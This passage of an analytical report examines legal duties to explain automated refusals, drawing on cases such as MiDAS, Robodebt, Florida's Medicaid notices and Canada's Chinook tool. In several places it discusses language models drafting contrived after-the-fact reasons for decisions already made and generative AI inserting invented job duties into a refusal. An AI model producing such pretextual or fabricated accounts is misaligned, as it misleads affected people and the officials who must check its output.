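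English courts are somewhat more flexible about reasons given after the decision. In *Ermakov* (1995), Westminster council had refused housing to a homeless applicant, and in court its officer gave a different reason from the one in the decision letter. The Court of Appeal would not rely on the new reason. It allowed later evidence mainly for "elucidation not fundamental alteration, confirmation not contradiction". According to Ferrari Zumbini, the line between clarifying a reason and replacing it is blurred in practice. Civil law systems accept late reasons less readily, and in Italy or Spain an explanation first given in court would probably not save a refusal issued without reasons.

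Under these cases, an explanation generated after the verdict can expand on the ground the policy layer acted on, but it can't substitute a different one. If the log shows that a shared bank account raised the score, a later letter can describe the account and the other applications that used it. But if a language model run on the file the following week finds that the tenancy agreement is unsigned, the office has a new reason and must make a new decision before relying on it.

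The case is harder if the log contains only the score. The office could rerun the same version of the model on the same inputs and work out which facts mattered. That seems closer to elaborating on the original reason than to inventing a new one, because it examines the calculation that actually blocked the payment. But none of the courts in these cases had to consider a reason reconstructed this way, and a judge might well object that nobody at the office knew the reason when it refused the claim. Recording the main factors with the verdict would avoid this objection.

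*Chenery Unmasked* criticises the American rule as too absolute, since relying on a later reason is sometimes sensible. If a tenant's assets plainly exceed the limit, cancelling a badly explained refusal and then reissuing it helps nobody. But the case for a strict rule is stronger when software writes the letters, because a language model can draft a plausible ground for refusing almost any application in seconds, while an official who wants a better reason has to find one.

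### Reasons that are not the real ones

A reason can also be false even when the official gives it on the day of the decision. In 2018 the US commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, decided to add a citizenship question to the census, saying the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that Ross had wanted the question from the start and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question but thought it was his job to "find the best rationale". In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court concluded that the stated reason seemed contrived and sent the decision back.

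The Court stressed that such cases are rare. Judges normally accept an agency's stated reasons, even if it also had other motives, and they examine officials' thinking only when there is a strong showing of bad faith. Justice Thomas, dissenting in part, thought even this exception would invite endless accusations of pretext.

A language model that is given a denial and told to justify it must, like Ross's policy director, find reasons for a decision already made. The result can be contrived even without any intent to deceive. A tenant's lawyer might need only the denial letter and one line of the audit log to prove that the stated reason differs from the actual one. That could be much easier than in the census case, where the parties added more than 12,000 pages of internal material to the record.

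### What statutes require

Several statutes and one ruling on the GDPR go into more detail than the general tests. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check found her not creditworthy. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be sufficient, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

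Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrets to withhold information. The Court held that a company cannot decide for itself whether trade secrets justify this. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. This remains the law, although the Digital Omnibus proposal would make it easier for companies to refuse personal data requests they consider abusive.

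Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system, has legal or similarly significant effects, and in the person's view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also applies when an official makes the final decision. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so it probably covers the housing office's fraud model. It probably doesn't cover the asset rule, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only executes rules written by people.

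The Act's timetable set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act would keep that date but postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For most listed uses, the postponement would last until December 2027 at the latest. Until those rules are in force, an operator could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to. That argument is a weak reason to withhold an explanation, because *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* already applies to fully automated refusals.

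Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to notify a rejected applicant, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must either give specific reasons or explain how to obtain them. The regulation rules out two common answers: that the applicant failed the lender's internal standards, and that they did not reach a qualifying score. The official commentary requires the reasons to match the factors the lender actually considered, and suggests that giving more than four is unlikely to help. A November 2025 proposal to amend Regulation B dealt with discrimination and would not change these notice rules.

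Regulation B would forbid a lender from giving "fraud score 0.83" as its reason. But the lender doesn't have to explain why a factor counted against the applicant. "Another applicant used your bank account" might satisfy the regulation without any link to a rule the applicant had broken. A public body that has to meet the *State Farm* test has to explain that link.

A similar rule applies to prior authorisation, which means an insurer approving a treatment before the patient receives it. Since 1 January 2026, a federal rule has required private Medicare plans, Medicaid programmes and some other insurers to give a specific reason when they deny a request for anything other than a drug. The government's examples include naming the coverage criteria the patient did not meet and explaining why the documents did not support the treatment. The insurer must give the reason to the doctor or hospital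 that made the request, who can often correct the problem and resubmit. Older rules govern the notice to the patient.

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest to a full template. It has applied to all online hosting services since February 2024, with some exceptions for small matters such as bulk spam. When a service removes a post or suspends an account for illegal content or a breach of its terms, it must tell the user:

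- what it has restricted and for how long;
- the facts it relied on;
- whether it used automated means to find the content or to decide;
- the law or contract term it applied, and why the content breaches it;
- how to challenge the decision.

The statement must also be specific enough to let the user mount that challenge effectively.

### Whether automated decisions need their own standard

Some administrative lawyers argue that the existing standard for human decision-makers is enough. The law requires caseworkers to connect the facts of the case to the legal rule, and has never required them to describe what happened in their brains or explain where their instincts came from. On this view, publishing a model's weights would be as useless to a tenant as a scan of the official's brain, and the law should require the same letter whether a person or a machine made the decision. A single standard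 also prevents an agency from using complicated software as an excuse for a vaguer letter.

Others think automation requires something extra. Ferrari Zumbini finds that legal systems have kept the duty to give reasons but changed what it takes to comply. Dutch authorities, for instance, must explain the part an algorithm played, the choices they made about its input data, and how those data led to the outcome. Ferrari Zumbini attributes the change to the order of reasoning. An official applies a rule to the facts to reach a conclusion, whereas a machine-learning model produces the conclusion first and the authority must then work out what supports it.

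Pasquale goes further and argues that in many cases a human should write the reasons, in response to the affected person's arguments. Nevada planned to have a Google AI system draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals, which would cut the work from three hours to five minutes, with a human referee approving each one. Pasquale doubts that a referee who signs such a draft has really considered the case. He cites the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, in which a minister relied on a summary of people's representations about a sacred site. The court held that the minister had to consider the representations themselves. Pasquale would exempt simple, low-stakes decisions, such as those on online fishing licences, if the person can appeal to a human who is reasonably easy to reach.

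Having a person write the reasons doesn't guarantee that they thought about the case, however. Pasquale acknowledges that it may be very hard to find out afterwards whether an official considered an argument or left a machine to answer it. Requiring a person to sign every letter could result only in someone spending five minutes on each one before signing it.

The comparison with brain scans is right that a tenant needs the rule and the facts, not the model's weights. But the reasons in the letter have to be checked differently when they come from a model. An official can usually report what they relied on and answer questions about it. People misremember and rationalise, but courts have long experience of testing their accounts. A fraud model supplies only a number, so the office needs separate evidence that the facts in its letter produced that number.

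The existing standard already requires this because it calls for the actual grounds, so applying it unchanged to a classifier is more demanding than it sounds. The only useful addition to the letter itself is a plain statement of what the software did, since a tenant who doesn't know that software was involved can't ask whether it made a mistake. The reasoning should still be given in a written paragraph, although Ferrari Zumbini suggests it need not be. A tenant with an eviction hearing in a week can read a paragraph but can't reconstruct a system's logic.

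### Six elements and three notices

No single law in this section requires all of the following elements, but together they cover what the courts and statutes ask for.

| Element | What the notice should tell the person | Main legal support |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What the operator has refused or held | DSA Article 17 |
| Rule | The term of the scheme, law or contract behind the refusal | *State Farm*, DSA Article 17 |
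| Decisive facts | The facts that changed the result | *Porter*, Regulation B, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* |
| Role of automation | What the software did and whether a person was involved | AI Act Article 86, DSA Article 17 |
| Answer | The operator's response to the person's main point | *Porter*, *Vavilov* |
| Appeal | Whom to contact, how and by when | DSA Article 17 |

The housing office could refuse the $900 grant with a notice like this:

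> We have assessed your application for an emergency rent grant. It did not meet our verification standard (fraud score 0.83, maximum 0.80), so we cannot make a payment. An automated system made this decision.

The notice is inadequate even though every statement in it is true. The tenant learns the outcome and that software made the decision, but not which term of the scheme is at issue, what in the application raised the score, or how to appeal. The decimal places make the notice look precise but give the tenant nothing to dispute.

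If the shared bank account raised the score, and the scheme allows one grant per household, an adequate notice might read:

> We have refused your application for a $900 emergency rent grant. The scheme allows one grant per household (section 4), and your application gives the same bank account as two others we received in April. Our software treated it as a possible repeat claim by one household and blocked the payment without a member of staff reviewing it first. It would have allowed the payment if the account had not matched. We accept that your rent is overdue and that you have an eviction hearing on 14 May, as you told us. Neither is a reason for the refusal. If the other people who use this account are not part of your household, please tell us. You can ask an officer to review the decision by calling the number below before 9 May. The officer can approve the grant before your hearing.

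The office can send this notice only if it is true. The office must have rerun the same version of the model without the matching account before claiming that the payment would have gone through, and someone must have confirmed the arrears and the hearing date. The office must also have relied on the household rule when it refused, rather than finding the rule afterwards to fit the score. The notice leaves out the other applicants' names to protect them.

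An adequate notice can still accompany a bad decision. A shared account may be too little evidence for a refusal. The notice makes that weakness visible, and an official who had to approve the wording might decide to escalate the claim instead. The office would then write:

> We have not yet decided your application for a $900 emergency rent grant. Our software has paused it so that an officer can check one point. The scheme allows one grant per household, and your application gives the same bank account as two others. Please tell us by 8 May who uses the account and whether they are part of your household. A short explanation is enough for now. An officer will decide by 12 May, because you told us that your eviction hearing is on 14 May. If we miss that date, you can ask for an urgent review as if we had refused.

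The tenant receives the same question in this notice before the refusal, when an answer can still prevent it. The notice also commits the office to a decision by 12 May, so an officer must be free to make it by then.

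## Making a refusal specific enough to challenge: lessons from benefit cases

Benefit agencies used software to refuse people long before AI agents had policy layers. In five American states and in Australia, automated systems cut off money or care, and many of the people affected could not work out why. Most of these systems used formulas and database rules rather than machine learning, so a rule engine could easily repeat their faults.

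Courts ruled against the systems on several grounds. Some rulings concern missing reasons, which an agency can fix with a better notice. In other cases the agency had adopted its formula improperly, the formula was unreliable, or the evidence did not support the decision that the statute required. A clearer notice would not have fixed those problems, although it might have exposed them sooner.

### An amount without its calculation

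Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for care at home through Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. An assessor records what a person needs, and a formula uses the answers to set the budget. In July 2011 the state changed the formula, and many budgets fell. The state's notices gave the new amount without explaining the drop.

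Twelve Idaho residents sued, alleging that the state had cut their benefits by as much as 40% and refused to disclose the calculation because the formula was a "trade secret", according to National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. Without the calculation, residents could not tell whether the assessor had recorded fewer needs than the year before or the formula now allotted less money for the same needs. They therefore could not tell whether to correct the assessment or challenge the formula.

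In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped the state from reducing budgets without adequate notice. It held that constitutional due process requires an agency to give its reason "in sufficient detail that the affected party can prepare a responsive defense" (quoted in Courthouse News). The 2011 notices failed because they did not specify why the budgets had decreased.

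Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015) explains that Medicaid's rules require an agency to give notice with reasons whenever it takes "action" on a person's claim. The court treated Idaho's lower budgets as a reduction in covered services, rejecting the state's argument that calculating them did not trigger the right to a hearing. As in *SCHUFA*, a calculation that largely settled the outcome counted as more than a preliminary step.

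The state also drafted a replacement notice, but the US District Court for the District of Idaho rejected that too because it still did not explain the reductions. The court said the notice made it very hard for participants to find out why their budgets had fallen and left them unable to challenge the cuts effectively. The appeals court decided it had no jurisdiction to review this part of the case.

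In 2016 the trial judge ruled on the formula itself, holding that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights" (quoted in the ACLU's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare*). The state had discarded about two-thirds of its records because so many were incomplete or wrong, then built the formula from the rest. The ruling again rested on due process, but it concerned accuracy. The budgets would have been just as unreliable if the state had fully explained the arithmetic to every participant.

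The two rulings are connected in practice, because nobody could show that the formula was unreliable as long as the state kept it secret. The original order restored about $30 million of assistance a year, and the later settlement covered about 4,000 people.

Arkansas made a similar change to home care for people with serious physical disabilities. Nurses had used their own judgment to decide how many hours of help each person needed. From 2016, an algorithm sorted people into groups based on a questionnaire, and the group largely determined their hours. *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) records the plaintiffs' allegation that the switch cut their hours by an average of 43%.

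*Ledgerwood*, which often appears in discussions of algorithms and explanation, is a ruling about how the state makes rules, not about individual notices. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the new system because the state had probably failed to follow the required procedure. When the department consulted the public, it had not properly disclosed that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgment. A trial judge struck the rule down on that ground in 2018.

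In a separate case, *Jacobs v. Gillespie*, a federal judge found in 2016 that Arkansas's letters had not adequately explained the cuts to the people affected. Under that ruling, the state could have kept the algorithm if it had explained each reduction, but *Ledgerwood* required it to stop using the algorithm regardless of how good the letters were.

The distinction matters to the housing office because it chose its own 0.80 threshold. If the law requires the office to consult the public before adopting a rule that decides who gets a grant, giving each tenant a clear explanation of the threshold does not make up for skipping the consultation.

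More detailed letters in Arkansas might still have exposed a mistake. During the litigation the state learned that the software mishandled cerebral palsy, and most of the people affected had received too few hours. A letter listing the conditions that counted towards the result would have let someone with cerebral palsy see that theirs was missing.

### A stock reason without the facts

Florida's Medicaid case is the most recent and most detailed. During the pandemic, federal law largely prevented states from removing people from Medicaid. When that protection ended, Florida rechecked the eligibility of more than four million people between April 2023 and March 2024. The *Findings of Fact & Conclusions of Law* (2026) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida run to 273 pages and describe step by step how a termination notice was produced.

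A case worker enters a family's income into a mainframe from 1991. The system works out whose income counts and compares the monthly total, after certain deductions, with a limit for that kind of applicant. If the total is too high, the case worker closes the benefit. This creates a code, which the system uses overnight to assemble a notice from templates and stock reasons.

The lawsuit, *Chianne D.*, covered people who had lost Medicaid because of their income and whose notices gave neither the income the state had used nor the limit it had applied. A smaller group within that class received notices that also gave no stock reason, or only stock reasons that did not mention income.

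Income is easy to get wrong. Suppose a mother earns $600 every two weeks, but a case worker records the pay as weekly. Her monthly income is then calculated as $2,600 instead of $1,300. She may well believe a notice that states only that her income is too high, but if the notice gives the figure of $2,600 a month, she can see the mistake at once. The court found that this kind of error can occur, along with typing errors, outdated information and missed deductions. The number of people counted in the calculation can also differ from the number living in the home, so a family also needs to know how many people were counted.

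Florida's system made the notices still harder to check by combining everything that happened to a family on one day into a single letter. A mother might receive reasons covering several children and programmes, including food assistance, and have to match each reason to the right person. The judge wrote that the evidence showed "the fallacy of that logic", rejecting the department's view that one letter would be less confusing than many.

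When someone failed the test for full Medicaid, the system also deleted that calculation as it checked them for a more limited programme, which has no income limit. The underlying data survived, but anyone who opened the file afterwards saw a different income figure and no limit to compare it with. This may help explain why, as Venkatasubban (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds ruling that Florida's Medicaid termination notices were unconstitutional*, the state's own employees sometimes couldn't tell whose coverage was ending or why.

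A policy layer could lose a reason in the same way. If the layer blocks a $900 grant and the agent proposes a $300 loan instead, the office needs to keep the verdict on the grant, because that is the refusal the tenant will want to challenge.

Florida argued that due process did not require a notice to include individual facts. According to the Florida Health Justice Project's *FHJP Court Victory* (2026), the state said that the public is presumed to know the law, and that anyone who wanted more information could call or visit an office. But the judge found the call centre understaffed. The state had written its policy manual for employees, and the table of income limits had a column labelled "Family Size" that did not refer to family size. The judge wrote that she understood the table only after hearing a good deal of testimony about it.

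The state's other main objection was cost. Its lawyers told the court that adding case-specific details would be an "extra-large project" and would draw money and staff from other work. The judge accepted that the template would have to change but pointed out that the details were already in the state's computers, according to the Tampa Bay Times' *Florida failed to give due process to thousands kicked off Medicaid* (2026). Under her order, Florida fixed the notices within months, as Venkatasubban reported in *Florida said it couldn't fix confusing Medicaid notices* (2026). This is a useful precedent for operators, because an operator whose policy layer has just compared two numbers can hardly argue that including them in the refusal would be too expensive.

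In January 2026 the court held that the notices violated due process. The judge called them "vague, confusing and often incorrect and misleading", and warned that the state would inevitably make errors in so large a programme and that eligible people who could not spot them would lose care (quoted in the Miami Herald). On 4 November 2026 the federal appeals court for the region upheld both the ruling and the injunction. Venkatasubban reported that Florida must now tell people the figures it used before ending their coverage over income.

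*Chianne D.* rules only on notice. The plaintiffs dropped a separate claim under the Medicaid statute in 2025, and the court did not find the income limits unlawful. Florida may therefore keep using the same mainframe and limits, as long as it shows people the result.

The failures in the Tennessee case, *A.M.C. v. Smith*, were wider. In August 2024 a federal judge found that TennCare, the state's Medicaid programme, had violated due process, the Medicaid statute and the Americans with Disabilities Act. The National Health Law Program's *AMC Case Explainer* (2024) groups the findings into problems with the termination notices, problems with the hearings and the state's failure to identify people who qualified because of a disability. Better notices would have helped with the first group, but the state would still have had to fix its hearings and screening.

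The misleading notices in the Tennessee case are particularly relevant to default denials. The plaintiffs won, at least in part, on the claim that the notices misled people into thinking TennCare had considered every basis on which they might qualify (Tennessee Justice Center). Someone who no longer qualifies as the parent of a young child may still qualify because of a disability, but a notice implying that the state has checked everything discourages them from raising the disability.

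Those who did object faced hidden policies for reconsidering cases and unwritten appeal policies that contradicted the written rules, according to court findings reported by Selendy Gay (2024), a law firm that represented the enrollees. The judge wrote that people should not need "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering" to receive the Medicaid they are entitled to. He sent the parties to mediation over the remedy, and a later order clarified that the ruling was not yet final and could not yet be appealed.

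If the housing scheme has a hardship exception that is missing from the policy layer, a default denial worded as "you are not eligible" would mislead a tenant in the way Tennessee's notices did. The office could accurately write that it has refused the claim under the ordinary rules and has not yet considered the hardship exception.

### Accusations that silence confirms

People in Idaho and Florida at least knew they had lost something because of a budget or an eligibility rule, but Michigan's unemployment agency accused people of fraud. Its system, MiDAS, began operating in October 2013 and looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. It sometimes spread a worker's wages evenly across a quarter, so someone who worked in January, lost the job and honestly claimed benefits in March could appear to have earned wages in March.

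MiDAS sent claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. They had ten days to reply. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked, and if nobody answered, the software issued a finding of fraud. The notice told people that they had misled the agency or concealed information, but didn't specify what information. The agency could then demand the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the sum, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

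The agency later reviewed its findings, and the error rates in circulation differ because they cover different sets of findings. A first review covered 22,427 findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement, and 93% were wrong. The full review, completed in 2017, covered 40,195 such findings, of which 85% were wrong. It also covered 22,589 findings in which a person had played some part, and 44% of those were wrong. These are error rates among people the agency had accused. They don't show how often MiDAS was wrong about claimants in general, most of whom were never accused.

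The 44% figure is a reason not to treat human involvement as a remedy in itself. An employee who reviews the same unexplained discrepancy as the software, without a reply from the claimant, has little basis for a different conclusion.

Neither of the leading MiDAS rulings specifies what a fraud notice must contain. In *Bauserman* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held 4–3 that claimants could sue the state for damages for violating the Michigan constitution's due process guarantee. The state later settled for $20 million. In *Cahoo* (2019), a federal appeals court refused to dismiss due process claims against agency officials, because the right to notice and a hearing before losing unemployment benefits was already well established. Both courts were deciding whether claims could proceed, so they took the claimants' account of events as true.

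Australia's Robodebt scheme used a bad calculation and demanded that people disprove it. From 2016 the government compared the income that benefit recipients had reported every two weeks with their annual income from tax records. Where it lacked the fortnightly details, it divided the annual income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount each fortnight.

Suppose a student received benefits from July to December while earning nothing, then found a job and earned A$26,000 by the following June. Averaging that income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight. The student correctly reported no income for the first 13 fortnights, but the average makes it look as though they failed to declare A$13,000 and therefore owe a debt.

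In the letters, the government asked recipients to confirm or correct their income, sometimes for periods several years earlier. If they did not reply, or could no longer find their payslips, it used the averaged figure. This reversed the burden of proof, since the law required the government to establish that a person owed money before demanding it. The letters also did not make clear to many people that the figure was an average. If the government had told a student that it assumed earnings of A$1,000 for a fortnight in August, the student could have replied that the job began in January.

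Deanna Amato, a council worker in Melbourne, learned of her alleged debt after the government took her tax refund. She sued and the government conceded. In November 2019, with both sides' consent, the Federal Court declared the demand invalid. The demand in *Amato* failed because the government lacked evidence for the decision that the statute required. Averaged income alone could not satisfy an official that she owed a debt. No wording of the letter would have changed that. To be fully candid, the government would have had to admit that it did not know what she had earned in any given fortnight.

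Under Robodebt, the Australian government unlawfully raised debts against about 433,000 people. A royal commission, the country's most formal type of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It recommended that future automated decisions come with a clear route to review and a plain-language explanation of the process, and that the business rules and algorithms be published so independent experts could examine them. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims A$475 million on top of an earlier settlement.

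Discussions of notices usually give too little weight to independent scrutiny of the rules. A recipient could say that their own average was wrong, but an outside expert who read the rule could have pointed out that averaging would be wrong for almost anyone with irregular work. Giving reasons to individuals is a slow way to find a fault that affects hundreds of thousands of people, especially when many of them pay without complaining.

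### The same faults in an agent's denial message

A policy layer's messages can easily have the same faults if the operator passes them on to the public unchanged. The table gives four messages the housing office might send, with invented details.

| Message to the tenant | What is missing | A version the tenant could answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Refused under rule GRANT-ELIG-07." | The facts behind the code | "The limit is $5,000 and we recorded assets of $5,040, including $700 in a joint account." |
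| "Fraud score 0.83, maximum 0.80." | What produced the number | "Your application gives the same bank account as two others." |
| "Failed checks: household, documents, address." | Which check decided the result | "The household check blocked the payment. The other two would not have done so." |
| "Refused: suspected fraud." | The fact that the tenant never replied | "We asked who uses the account and have not received an answer." |

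The first message repeats Florida's fault. Even under a clear rule, the tenant cannot challenge the refusal without the recorded figure. With it, the tenant may be able to show that half of the joint account belongs to a sister, which would bring the total down to $4,690, below the limit. Replacing the code with "your assets exceed the limit" would improve the style but leave out the same facts.

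Giving the tenant only a score repeats Idaho's mistake of giving an amount without showing how it was calculated. Idaho could have shown which recorded needs had changed and how much money each was worth. A classifier's calculation may be much harder to explain in a sentence, but the tenant needs the explanation just as much. The office can't meet that need by stating the model's overall accuracy.

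A list of failed checks can waste a tenant's time, even if it seems to disclose everything, when it doesn't show which check blocked the payment. A tenant with a week until an eviction hearing might spend three days getting a signature on the tenancy agreement, only to learn that the missing signature was a minor warning and the household check had blocked the payment. Florida's combined letters created a related problem because families had to work out which reason applied to which person. If two checks would each have blocked the payment, the notice has to identify both, or the tenant will fix one problem and be refused again because of the other.

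The fourth message is the most serious because it turns a missing reply into an accusation, as MiDAS did. This can happen in an escalation if the layer sends the tenant a question, waits ten days and then denies the payment under the label that triggered the question, even though the office has learned nothing more about fraud. The office should record the lack of a reply as the ground and check that the question reached the tenant before deciding whether the scheme allows a refusal for that reason.

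An operator can test a notice for these faults before sending it. It can put a deliberate mistake into a sample case, such as recording fortnightly pay as weekly, and give the resulting notice to someone who has only the applicant's own papers. If that person cannot find the mistake, a real applicant probably couldn't either. The test does not show whether the rule is lawful or the formula is sound, so the operator has to check those separately, preferably before the first refusal goes out.

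## Tying the reasons to the evidence: lessons from immigration cases

A refusal can give a clear ground and still ignore the applicant's evidence. Immigration judges see this often, because applicants submit long files and officers decide many of them quickly, increasingly with help from software. The leading cases come from Canada, and in them an officer made the final decision. They therefore show how courts treat a tool that helps a person refuse an application, rather than a policy layer that refuses on its own.

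### What Chinook does

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), introduced Chinook in 2018 as a Microsoft Excel tool for temporary visas and permits. According to IRCC's *Processing aids*, Chinook displays information from the department's main case system on one screen, so officers don't have to wait for several screens to load. Officers can prepare their decision in Chinook, along with their reasons if they refuse, and the main system then imports both. The department says the tool has increased the number of applications an office can process by up to 35%.

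Litigation has revealed more about how it works. One module sorts applicants' details, such as age and marital status, into columns. Another gives officers ready-made reasons for refusal, which they can adapt to the applicant. Officers can open the application itself at the same time.

IRCC says that Chinook uses no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions. But Chinook also displays notes from other automated tools, some of which use advanced analytics. Officers can add keywords to flag a concern or to speed up an application, such as for a wedding. The department withholds keywords that relate to investigations and risk profiles, according to IRCC's *CIMM* (2024), a briefing for a parliamentary committee. An applicant who asks whether Chinook uses AI would therefore get a truthful "no", even if the officer's screen showed a note from an automated tool. An operator could mislead a tenant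 in the same way by describing the software that sends the refusal and leaving out the model that supplied the score.

### Comparing the reasons with the file

Applicants have failed to overturn refusals in Canada's Federal Court when their only argument was that officers used Chinook software. In *Haghshenas* (2023), the applicant argued that AI had helped to refuse a work permit. Justice Brown found that a visa officer had made the decision, and held that a decision's reasonableness does not depend on whether AI played a part in it. Karas and Asadi point out in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (2026) that software remains open to scrutiny. An applicant has to connect the tool to a specific error, such as evidence that the officer overlooked.

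The applicant in *Raja* (2023) argued that the Chinook tool made the assessment unfair because it could extract data and generate notes faster than a traditional review. Justice Ahmed rejected this argument because the applicant had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to miss a key point or prevented a fair hearing.

Applicants did better when they compared the officer's reasons with their own documents. In *Safarian* (2023), the officer's notes on a refused study permit were largely stock phrases that Chinook appeared to have generated. Justice Grammond accepted that stock phrases are not automatically improper, but said a court must be able to see that the officer considered the facts and why they reached their conclusion. He found the reasons illogical and set the refusal aside.

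In *Khosravi* (2023), the applicant explained her study plan and career change in some detail, but the officer's reasons did not meaningfully respond. Justice Grammond held that the officer had not adequately considered the plan. He warned that a refusal may be unreasonable if the Chinook tool gives an officer a truncated view of the application, but he did not find that Chinook had caused the error in this case.

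The court took the same approach in *Mehrara* (2024). The officer wrote that it was unclear why a self-employed 38-year-old with a business in Iran would want to study in Canada, and that the course did not follow logically from the applicant's career. The applicant had sent detailed evidence linking the course to earlier education, work experience and business plans. Justice Battista set the refusal aside because the officer had not explained why she preferred her own conclusion to that evidence.

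A tenant could use the same method against a policy layer. If the housing office writes in its letter that the tenant "has not explained" the shared bank account, a judge can reject that reason after reading the tenant's note about the housemates who share the account. The judge doesn't need to know anything about the fraud model to do this.

However, the method doesn't catch reasons that fit the evidence but had nothing to do with the decision. A language model could draft a letter that discusses the tenant's note and calls it unconvincing, although the layer blocked the payment at 0.83 before any person or software had read the note. That letter would look more responsive than the officer's notes in *Safarian* and would make the refusal harder to overturn, even though nobody had considered the case more carefully.

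### What the government did not have to disclose

A tenant could expose such a letter only by obtaining the operator's records, and Canadian applicants have had little success obtaining comparable records. In *Mehrara*, the applicants asked for the officer's working notes, the Chinook spreadsheet and the "risk indicators" that the tool can display. Justice Battista held that the government did not have to produce any of them. He regarded the working notes as evidence of the officer's thoughts, which he considered at most marginally relevant to judging her reasons. Apart from those notes and the indicators, the spreadsheet only organised information already in the main case system.

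The request for the risk indicators was stronger. The judge said the applicants had raised legitimate concerns that a separate data-mining tool could supply problematic categories to Chinook, which might introduce bias. But their evidence also described safeguards between the two tools, the case notes showed no indicator on their file, and the officer testified that she did not know what the risk indicators were. The judge did warn the department that systematically deleting material that Chinook generates is not best practice.

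The legal scholar Paul Daly concludes in *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Administrative Law Matters) that applicants are entitled to know "not much at all" about the technology. He reads the judgment as requiring the government to disclose more only if the reasons themselves suggest that software made the decision unreasonable or unfair. He notes that this is consistent with deliberative secrecy, the rule that keeps a decision maker's internal deliberations from the courts unless there is some reason to suspect illegality. He thinks people worried about these tools would do better to make access-to-information requests and press for new legislation.

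Deliberative secrecy is poorly suited to a policy layer. The rule lets officials consider a view and abandon it before they commit themselves. That purpose does not apply to a fraud model, whose score is more like a document in the file than an official's private thoughts. If a court treated the score and its inputs as working notes, the tenant might never be able to show that the reason in the letter was not the one that blocked the payment.

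IRCC now sends officers' decision notes with refusal letters, according to its *Explaining application refusals* (2025), so applicants can immediately check the notes against their applications. But the notes contain what the officer wrote, and applicants may still not know what the software displayed while the officer was writing.

### Facts that the applicant never supplied

In February 2026, IRCC refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a health scientist at McMaster University in Ontario with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. In its letter, IRCC described her job as wiring control circuits, building robot panels and programming, and concluded that her duties did not match the work experience she was claiming. *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026) reports that Adé had never done any of those tasks or claimed to.

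The letter also carried a disclaimer that IRCC had used generative AI to support its processing. The disclaimer said that an officer had verified all the generated content and that the AI had neither made nor recommended the decision, according to a Toronto Star report quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*. The Star believed this was the first time the department had explicitly mentioned generative AI in a refusal. Adé's lawyer, who said he would love to see what the officer saw, asked IRCC to reconsider the decision. IRCC reopened the file without a court ruling on how the false duties got into the letter.

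The department's general position is that its tools do not refuse applications or recommend refusal. IRCC's *Question Period Note*, a 2025 briefing for ministers, also said that the department did not allow generative AI tools such as ChatGPT to support decisions on applications. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published the month Adé received her refusal, mentions internal guidelines for using generative AI in processing applications. It classes "creating summaries" as an administrative task outside the decision-making process.

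That classification is hard to defend where the decision depends on the summary. If a tool gives an officer a false list of someone's job duties, the officer can correctly apply the rule for matching duties to an occupation and still refuse an applicant who qualifies. The department can still say that no software recommended the refusal. It isn't public whether this happened in Adé's case. But a housing agent that summarises a tenant's file for the policy layer creates the same risk, because a rule engine would apply the asset limit to any assets the summary wrongly lists.

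Adé could identify the mistake because the letter listed the duties; the disclaimer did little to help. If the letter had said only that her experience did not qualify, she might have assumed that an officer had judged her real job too harshly. An operator can catch such a mistake before sending a refusal by checking each fact in the notice against the applicant's documents. If someone at IRCC had searched Adé's application for the word "wiring", they presumably would not have found it.

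### Authorities that do not exist

In late 2026, courts in Canada and India overturned decisions that relied on court judgments nobody could find. News coverage often linked these cases to AI, but the courts made quite different findings about it.

Canada's refugee board granted Dezso Horvath refugee status in 2016. In December 2024 it revoked that status because of a Hungarian conviction for harassing a former partner, which he disputes. The main question was whether harassment counted as a serious crime. The board member quoted the Federal Court as saying that Canadian courts had "consistently held" that it did, but gave no reference. On 3 November 2026, Justice Grant found that the quotation did not appear in the court's judgments and sent the case back.

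The invented quotation concerned the judge because it seemed to answer the main question. He would not have been concerned about a missing reference to a real case or an accurate paraphrase of settled law. Fleury (2026) reports in *Jurisprudence fantôme à la SPR* that the government's lawyer called the quotation a typographical error, but the judge did not accept this. He said he did not know how it had arisen or, more importantly, what part it had played in the decision. He also criticised the member for ignoring Horvath's actual sentence, reportedly 180 hours of community work.

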